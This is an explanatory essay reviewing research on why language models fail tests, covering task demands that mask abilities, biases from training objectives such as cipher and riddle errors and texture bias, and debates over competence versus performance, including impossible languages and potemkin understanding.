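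If task demands hide abilities in language models as they do in children, they should hurt weaker models more. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this prediction in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested grammar and word prediction both by asking models questions and by measuring probabilities directly. They also had models either write or choose answers to puzzles such as this: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Models did better when the demands were lower, and the gap was largest for smaller or less trained models.

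The puzzles are weaker evidence than the grammar tests. A model that guesses will get about half of the two-way choices right but almost never write the correct answer, so guessing alone could produce a gap that shrinks as models improve. In the grammar tests, a model that guesses will get about half of the pairs right by either method.

The fairer method requires access to a model's probabilities, which isn't always available. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't let outsiders see them. The results also matter less to someone who just wants to use a model, because a person who asks a chatbot to check a sentence gets its written answer, however good the probabilities are.

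The second kind of factor is limits on computation. A chain of thought can ease these limits, but it also changes the text that the model reads. Huginn, an experimental model from 2025, avoids this problem by using latent reasoning, which means that it repeatedly updates its internal state to improve its answer before it writes anything. Researchers can choose the number of updates.

Millière and Rathkopf describe how Huginn filled the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few updates, Huginn gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more updates, it gave the correct answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability. The question and the weights were the same throughout, so the first answer can't have been due to a bad prompt or missing training.

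The third kind, interference, is easiest to see in small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that such a network can develop a general method for adding while it still has memorized answers to the training sums. Until further training removes the memorized answers, they interfere with the general method on new sums, so the network's low test scores underestimate what it has learned.

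Nanda's team could tell this by looking inside a very simple network, but it is much harder to show in a full language model. The claim that models suppress a correct count of the r's in "strawberry" was also about interference, and the evidence for it was weak.

### Nested clauses

The best-known unfair comparison in language concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The outer verb, "are", has to agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man".

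Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds...". They compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong verb forms. Without the phrase "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". With the phrase, all four did worse than chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets...", for instance, they usually gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds". People in an earlier experiment had also found the inner verb difficult, but they did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a shortcoming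 in processing nested structure.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people and the models hadn't taken the same test. As Millière and Rathkopf explain, the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got each sentence with no preparation. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. Language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had been tested on. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that people may also need some practice before they can handle the hardest sentences.

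Lampinen's result refutes the claim that transformers in general can't do this. It also complicates the advice to measure probabilities, because Lakretz's team did so and still underestimated what transformers could do. A model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a sentence with no context may not be the best test of its abilities. But the examples may also have taught the models something new. Training may have done the same for the people, so the comparison is fair either way.

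### Can any failure be excused?

The main objection to this view is that nothing could refute it. Whenever a model fails, defenders of the view can blame some obstacle, and if removing it doesn't help, they can blame another. Anything can also pass a test if it is given enough of the answer, so a model that passes with help may not have the ability being tested.

Grzankowski and colleagues think a failure should normally make us less confident that a system has an ability, because a system with the ability should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough. In their view, we can resist this conclusion only if we have a better explanation of the failure. Naming something that might have gone wrong isn't enough.

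Millière and Rathkopf call answering questions about grammar a genuine demand because it lowers the model's score, and an auxiliary one because it is conceptually separate from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their reasoning suggests that a better explanation would have to identify an obstacle separate from the ability in question and show that removing it restores success.

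The notebook fails the first condition because working out the answers is the ability in question. The chimpanzee Nim failed the second. Speech is separate from grammar, but signing didn't enable him to learn grammar. When several plausible excuses have failed, we have good reason to think the ability is missing. Firestone thought he had found such a case in networks that couldn't judge whether two shapes were the same, but Funke and colleagues then trained a deeper network to do it. Until someone removes the obstacle and tests again, the excuse is only a hypothesis, and the failure is still some evidence that the ability is missing.

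Help can supply an ability as well as reveal one, so the second condition also requires asking whether the same help would benefit a system that lacks the ability. Extra updates would not help a copy of Huginn with random weights, so any ability they reveal must come from Huginn's training. It's harder to tell whether examples in a prompt reveal an ability or supply it.

The first condition causes more trouble, because people can disagree about what an ability includes, as they did in a dispute about analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

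Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried similar problems with the alphabet in a scrambled order. If it begins J, R, A, Q, M, E, T, B, and JRA changes to JRM, then QME should change to QMB, because the last letter moves forward two places. The models did worse on such problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. People have to keep track of places too, but they can easily look back at the printed alphabet.

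Counting is separate from analogy if reasoning by analogy means finding a relation in one case and carrying it over to another. "Hot is to cold as tall is to short," for example, requires no counting. But Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know how general the ability was, especially whether it would extend to unfamiliar material, so following an unfamiliar order was part of what they were testing. The two sides could agree on every result and still disagree about whether counting is separate from analogy.

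The second condition is easier to settle. Researchers could print each letter's position beside it, which leaves the model to find the relation itself. This is better than letting the model run a program, because a program can do more than count. Researchers could also use the scrambled alphabet for problems that require only a single step, or ask the model to count along it without any analogy. If models failed the counting questions about as often as the analogies, it would be plausible that trouble with counting explains their failures.

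So far, the two conditions don't fully vindicate the models. The drop in scores is good evidence that their skill was less general than the 2023 results suggested, but weak evidence that they couldn't reason by analogy. Webb's explanation predicts that models that count reliably will do about as well with a scrambled alphabet as with the ordinary one. If they still do much worse, counting was not the problem.

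## The view that failures follow from what training rewards

In 2020 Marcus prompted GPT-2 with "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Trenton is in New Jersey, so Marcus counted this as a failure to infer that the speaker's language was English. Scott Alexander disagreed in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Americans who grew up speaking English almost never tell each other they are fluent in it, so someone who mentions a fluent language after growing up in Trenton probably means a different one. A later version of GPT-3 also produced "Spanish", then described the speaker as a proud Latina. When Alexander used a prompt that called more clearly for a deduction, "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model produced "English".

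If Alexander is right, the model gave likely text where Marcus wanted a deduction. Pretraining rewards predicting what people wrote and doesn't separately reward sound reasoning. Likely text usually agrees with sound reasoning, but not always. Marcus also marked GPT-2 wrong for continuing "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English", which a German writing in English might say.

These are only a handful of prompts, and Alexander explained the answers after seeing them. The Trenton prompt was also a poor test of deduction, so the test itself could be at fault. But a failure can also come from training when the test is fair. A question may have one clear answer that the architecture can produce, yet the network may have learned something else that earned as much credit in training. On this third diagnosis, the failure comes from the training objective and data. Some researchers explain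 hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, in the same way.

### Predicting failures from probability

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to predict failures before looking for them. Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in a model's later behavior. The paper compares these traces to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

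Their main example is the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Only one message fits a given code and shift, so it shouldn't matter whether that message is a common sort of sentence. To explain why it might matter to a language model, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

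P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the input is the coded message and the output is the decoded one. For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer, so P(output) has no effect. But a network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose the right answer contains the word "chanted", and the network estimates P(input | output) at 0.9 for that answer and 0.01 for the same sentence with "changed". If the sentence with "changed" is 200 times as probable in ordinary text, it wins, because 0.01 × 200 = 2 is more than 0.9 × 1. (These numbers are invented, but the error is real. GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" with "changed" in place of "chanted".)

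McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text and when the task is common in the training data. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, because networks can often handle unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

They tested five models on 11 tasks, and the results mostly fit this view. When each letter was shifted 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages if the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% if it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Task frequency had a larger effect. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% for every other shift. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations,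 including "To be or not to be". Input probability had little effect on most tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, which a model can't work out from the name and must have seen in training.

These comparisons are good evidence against an architectural limit, at least for this task. Decoding a shift of 12 takes the same kind of computation as decoding a shift of 13, so an architecture that can do one can do the other. The encoding probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the models passed a test on the spelling of their tokens. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its scores on ciphers, but the differences remained.

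The phrase "what training rewards" covers two things here. One is how often a task occurs. If task i makes up a fraction fᵢ of the training text and its average penalty is Lᵢ, the total penalty is

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ + …

An improvement on the shift of 12 therefore lowers the total less than a hundredth as much as an equal improvement on the shift of 13. Developers could remove this imbalance by adding examples of the rarer shifts. The pull toward probable answers would be harder to remove, because the pretraining objective is to model which text is probable.

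Larger models should cope better with rare tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this by adding a task to the training data at different frequencies. Larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller models did, and models learned more frequent tasks first. But models learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced batches, apparently because they forgot some of it between batches. So part of the difficulty with rare tasks comes from how models are optimized rather than what training rewards.

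### Reasoning models and familiar puzzles

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, rising from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. But scores this high leave almost no errors to compare, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did worse on shift ciphers with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, except when the answer was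 highly probable.

An example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows a model favoring probable text even though it had written out its steps. GPT-4o correctly decoded "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue", with a shift of 6, as "good deeds bring joy". But when given the nonsense string "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, it answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", getting the second word right but turning the first into an English word.

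If this view is right, models may also fail more often on a slightly altered, easier version of a famous hard question than on the original, because they have learned the original's answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. Malek and colleagues changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial, because each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

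Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. To check whether the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings, such as soccer fans who switch teams. Gemini rose from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%. o3's gain is only about three puzzles, but all nine models in this comparison improved. The models applied the logic correctly more often when the wording didn't resemble a famous puzzle.

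*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the real ones.

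The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. People who know a riddle well might also miss the change, as many people miss the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Comparing riddles gives better evidence. The more completely a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern would result from learning to give the usual answer, not from poor reasoning in general.

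The models in that study had to answer without extended reasoning, which probably worsened their performance. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that scores dropped by more than 20% on average when famous probability puzzles were disguised, and the models that didn't use a chain of thought did worst. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so reasoning had not removed the effect by 2025.

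### Texture and shape

Researchers have tested this diagnosis most directly on image networks, because retraining them takes little compute. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, relied more on texture than on shape, although many had assumed that such networks recognize objects by shape. The study used images in which the two disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50.

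ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. To test how well a network can label these photographs from texture alone, the researchers used BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image. Even with patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. A network could therefore do well in training without learning much about overall shape.

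Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless as a clue. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time with no change to its architecture, so its earlier reliance on texture came from what its training data rewarded. The small-patch BagNet, trained on the same images, had the right label among its top five guesses for only 10% of the repainted images, compared with 79% for ResNet-50, because its architecture limited it.

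In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this kind of failure shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails under other conditions. They argue that many problems of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that animals and students do something similar.

Later findings on texture bias are harder to interpret. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their model matched human preferences between shape and texture better than any earlier model. But it differed from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models and found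 no clear relation between the size of the language part and the preference for shape. GPT-4V had one of the weakest preferences for shape. A prompt could also shift a model's preference without much loss of accuracy, so these models must have picked up information about both shape and texture.

Changing the training signal, like changing the images, can make networks rely more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still relied mostly on texture, but networks that also learned from language relied much more on shape.

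Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They argue that forcing a choice between shape and texture makes the results hard to interpret, so they suppressed shape, texture and color separately to see which loss reduced performance most. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), and that newer architectures or training methods reduce this reliance. If they are right, "texture bias" is partly the wrong name, since a BagNet could be using small outlines too. But retraining still changed how ResNet-50 classified the conflicting images. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images relied more on color and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, as we'd expect if networks learn whatever their data reward.

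### Does the view predict new failures?

Once we know about a failure, we can easily explain it by what training rewarded, because almost any wrong answer resembles something in the training data. Alexander's account of the Trenton prompt has this weakness, although he did at least test the account in a small way by rewording the prompt.

The work on probability is stronger. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the effect of probability as a prediction that researchers derived from the problem models are trained to solve, and then confirmed. The first version, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results from Claude 3, Llama 3 and o1 were new tests. Knowing only that a model is bad at ciphers would not lead anyone to expect it to decode a shift of 13 far better than a shift of 12.

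However, these predictions are only about which of two tasks will be harder, not by how much. The Bayesian argument doesn't imply that GPT-4's accuracy would fall to 13% on improbable sentences rather than 40%. The view is also hard to test on a model that gets nearly everything right. Making the tasks harder, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1, is a reasonable response, but it means that a high score alone can't refute the view. If a model made many errors and they were unrelated to frequency or probability, that would be strong evidence against the view.

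The rewards used in training can explain why a network was free to learn a shortcut, but not always why it learned that shortcut instead of the general rule. In Marcus's copying experiment, copying the last digit and always writing 0 earned the same credit, and the network learned to write 0 because of how its weights were arranged. Architecture also made a difference in the texture experiments. The networks AlexNet and VGG-16 were trained on the same photographs, but AlexNet chose the shape 43% of the time and VGG-16 only 17%. A defender of the architectural view can therefore accept all these results and still want an architecture that favors general rules. Learning barriers can also keep a network from learning the general rule, even when that rule would earn more credit.

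### Does later training remove the bias or cover it?

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects that the pretraining objective doesn't set the limits of a finished system, because post-training changes the model's probabilities and a harness can turn predicted text into actions. McCoy and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they expect a model that can run code to do well on their tasks.

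But a system can do well while still having the original bias. If later training only covered the bias rather than removing it, the bias should come back when tasks get harder or when the model has less room to reason. It did come back when o1 got harder tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions contradicted facts it had memorized.

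Studies of what reinforcement learning changes also suggest that a failure can hide an ability the model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a few of a pretrained model's tokens with those its reinforcement-trained version would have chosen. Accuracy improved, although most of the text still came from the pretrained model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) goes further, but only by assuming in its mathematical model that such training selects among existing skills without altering them.

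This evidence doesn't show that the bias is permanent. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct answers to math and programming problems, and those answers are seldom improbable in the way a jumbled sentence is, so the bias may have survived because nobody trained against it. ResNet-50 is encouraging because researchers reversed its preference for texture even though they started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs. The retraining took 60 passes through a dataset designed for the purpose, and the network still chose texture 19% of the time.

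The obvious experiment is to train language models on altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether this would help, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles. A model that improved only on riddles might just have learned that riddles can have plain answers. If it also stopped answering altered math puzzles with the famous answers to the originals, that would be much better evidence that training had removed the bias.

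## The view that networks have no competence separate from performance

People who ask whether training removed a bias or only hid it, or who say that a bad test hid an ability, assume that a network has abilities or biases distinct from its behavior. Some linguists and philosophers doubt that this is true of language models. They think people have a competence that helps explain their performance, but that a language model may have nothing corresponding to it.

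### A grammar with limits added on

Chomsky could call a nested sentence grammatical even though hardly anyone can follow it, because he treated grammar and memory as separate parts of the explanation. Pencil and paper help people follow such sentences without teaching them any new grammar, as we'd expect if the two are separate.

Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, used nested sentences in 2023 to argue against Steven Piantadosi, who had proposed language models as serious theories of human linguistic cognition. Katzir objected that language models don't separate competence from performance. Training adjusts all the weights to predict text, and nothing marks some of them as grammar and others as limits on memory. If a model gives a nested sentence a low probability, we can't tell from that alone whether the sentence breaks a rule or is just hard to process.

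He also objected that the models don't separate correctness from likelihood. A model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Suppose every token in a correct 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.1, and every token in an ungrammatical three-token string has a probability of 0.01. The correct sentence gets 10⁻²⁰ and the ungrammatical string gets 10⁻⁶, so no cutoff would accept the first and reject the second. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ in only a word or so, but then the researchers, not the model, are controlling for likelihood. Katzir (2026) still makes both objections and describes the problems as architectural.

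The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that we wouldn't learn about competence even from much better models. Developers train networks on performance, meaning text that people have produced, whereas linguists want to explain competence. Inferring competence from performance is reasonable if performance is competence plus noise. Dupre thinks the two can differ by any amount, so we might learn little about grammar from a network that predicts text very well.

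These are mainly objections to using language models as theories of people. A network could be a poor theory of how people know English and still have a competence of its own. The brain's connections aren't marked as grammar or memory either. Linguists separate grammar from memory because doing so explains human behavior, and we could divide up a network for the same reason.

Experiments have sometimes shown that a network's failure was a performance error, as with the small networks that learn modular addition and with Huginn, which only needed more updates. But each case took its own experiments, and nobody has done them for most failures of large models, so calling those failures performance errors is a guess.

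*Language Models as Models of Language* concludes that it may be premature to dismiss language models by appealing to the distinction between competence and performance, partly because researchers can control what a model learns from and change its internal states, which they can rarely do with people. Ramchand (2025) denies that language models should replace linguistic theory, but urges generative linguists, who follow Chomsky's approach, to develop better theories of how competence is linked to performance.

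### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

Generative linguists also argue that language models learn too much. In Chomsky's theory, children are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. An impossible language breaks those limits, for instance by placing a word according to how many words come before it. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language equally easily.

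The only experiment they cited was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. It found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, learned to make verbs agree with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim on a transformer. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words and others reversed them. In another, a marker for whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of right after it, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The researchers ran the training five times for each language and measured perplexity, which is

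perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity was lowest for unshuffled English and highest for random shuffling. The next highest was for a shuffle that applied one fixed reordering to all sentences of a given length. The differences were much smaller for reversed sentences and displaced markers, so Kallini and colleagues examined how well the models predicted the marker itself. The models predicted it best when it came right after the verb, but they also learned the counting rules fairly well. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learns real languages more easily because words that help to predict each other usually occur close together in them, and next-token training favors such short-range patterns.

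GPT-2 doesn't learn every impossible language as easily as English, but critics reply that its difficulty with some of them proves little. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and that the fixed shuffle is a different random language for each sentence length. Every learning method does badly on something, so they think the important result is that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) adds that the remaining differences could come from how complex the languages were, which may have nothing to do with grammar.

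The linguist Tim Hunter made a more specific objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024). Generative linguists think human grammar depends on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. But a rule that puts the marker right after the verb doesn't need phrases, because it can also be stated as counting zero words after the verb. The experiment therefore compared a short distance with a longer one.

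Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 found the real language easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, or about half. The results varied by alteration. Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and training schedule from the earlier study, and they admit that this could have changed the results. Their computing time suggests that they trained once on each dataset, compared with five times in the earlier study.

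The results seem to depend heavily on the setup. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final training penalty of 1.81 for reversed sentences and 0.83 for ordinary ones, also from single runs, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found little difference between the two.

Model size may matter too. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found that moving the marker four words raised perplexity by 32.9% in GPT-2 but by only 1.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, a model more than 100 times larger. For the fixed shuffle, the increase fell from 58.3% to 17.0%. But the larger models had already learned from ordinary text before the researchers trained them on impossible languages, so they may have learned to convert the altered sentences back into English, as an English speaker can learn to read backward. The results may therefore support Chomsky less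 than they appear to. We would have to train large models from scratch to find out which languages they learn easily.

It isn't clear that people would pass this test. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's coauthors, note in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people in a 2003 brain-imaging study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Generative linguists cite the study because the two versions engaged different brain regions. If people can learn both about equally fast while processing them differently, learning speed is a poor test of whether a network processes them alike.

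Futrell and Mahowald would rather ask which biases help a system learn language than whether models pass or fail. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes training models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages to answer this. The results could teach us a lot about learnability, but they won't settle whether a trained network has a competence, because a network that could also learn many impossible languages might still have learned English.

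### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A more direct challenge comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). We usually infer from a few good answers that someone understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues say this works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define it and write it wrongly.

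To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

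A keystone is a set of questions about a concept that people answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong in other cases. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were only façades. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, an exam written for people may not measure the models' understanding.

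The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to say whether examples fit the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. When a model had defined the concept correctly, its "potemkin rate" averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would mean guessing, so 0.55 means the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

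A model might have a concept that is wrong but consistent. To check, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked separately whether it fit the concept. Models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a second, automated test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The average rate on this test was 0.62, which is double the 31% that were wrong. The two tests probably don't measure the same defect, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, by far the least consistent models on the first, did better than average on the second, while o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

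The biggest weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that they didn't give the test to people. They give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't replace a comparison group. Some tasks involved judging whether Reddit posts showed a psychological bias, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about a particular post.

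Defining a concept may also be too easy to serve as a keystone. The researchers therefore also required several correct classifications, which made later success only modestly more likely. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

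One of Mancoridis and colleagues' main examples seems to support the ordinary distinction between competence and performance. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. They say no person would answer this way, but many people write bad verse and know it's bad. Tokens also carry little information about how words sound, so the encoding may have made rhyming harder. The encoding can't explain the errors in game theory, though.

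The study does give good reason not to assume that a model can apply a concept because it can define it. Definitions are common in training text, so a model can learn to produce one without learning to apply it. Zhang's examples with decimals support the same caution. The models in both studies are old, and current ones may make this error less often.

### Four substitutes for "underlying knowledge"

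If we don't want to say that a network knows a rule, we need another account of what it has when it has an ability, and researchers have proposed several. A model might answer 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" and do as well on other sums in English, but usually give a wrong number when asked the same questions in French.

One option is to look at the probabilities the model assigns, as Hu and Levy did for grammar. Suppose that after the French question it assigns probabilities of 0.4 to 67, 0.3 to 57 and 0.1 to 58. It would write 67, which is wrong, but it would pass a test of whether it gives 57 a higher probability than 58. Whether it passes in French therefore depends on which wrong answer we compare with 57. We also need a separate result for each language, and we can't tell from the probabilities whether one ability lies behind both.

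We could instead look for representations inside the model. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables reliable behavior, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. If a probe can read the correct sum from the network during the French question, that meets only the first condition. Researchers could then replace that state with the one for 58. If the French answer doesn't change, we have no good evidence that the model uses the sum in French. If the answer changes accordingly, the model may have worked out the sum and then garbled it. This method can distinguish two models that behave identically.

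*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) turns this kind of intervention into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers change the model's internal representation of something that should matter, such as one of the numbers, or something that shouldn't, such as the language. They then check whether the model gives the right answer for the changed representation. If half of the tests on our imagined model ended up in French and it failed only those, it would score 0.5. On this account, competence comes in degrees, and a model that relies on the language has less of it.

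The choice of method can change the result for real models too. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, found that internal probes and output probabilities gave different assessments of models' linguistic abilities. By their measures, training models to follow instructions improved performance but hardly changed competence.

Millière and Rathkopf take competence to be capacity under ideal conditions. They would probably judge the imagined model more generously, since English provides those conditions here. Reading French is separate from adding, so if the model succeeds once the question is translated, it can add and the French is an auxiliary factor. But it is hard to decide how much help ideal conditions may include. A model that had only memorized a list of sums would look competent if ideal conditions meant asking about sums on the list.

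The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin try to exclude such cases. In their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which its attempts at the task reliably succeed. An output counts as an attempt if that is the best explanation of it, but they don't mean that the model has intentions. For addition, one test for an attempt is whether the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would also have been 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

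Our imagined model passes this test in English, so it has the general ability to add, which requires only one suitable set of conditions. But Harding and Sharadin also describe abilities specific to a setting, where researchers consider only the changes that could come up there. French doesn't matter if every user writes in English, but if users write in both languages, translating the question becomes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. Because the model's answer does change, even its correct English answers don't count as attempts at adding under this test. That seems too harsh, but Harding and Sharadin don't treat the test as the only way to identify an attempt, and they advise caution when few attempts remain to judge.

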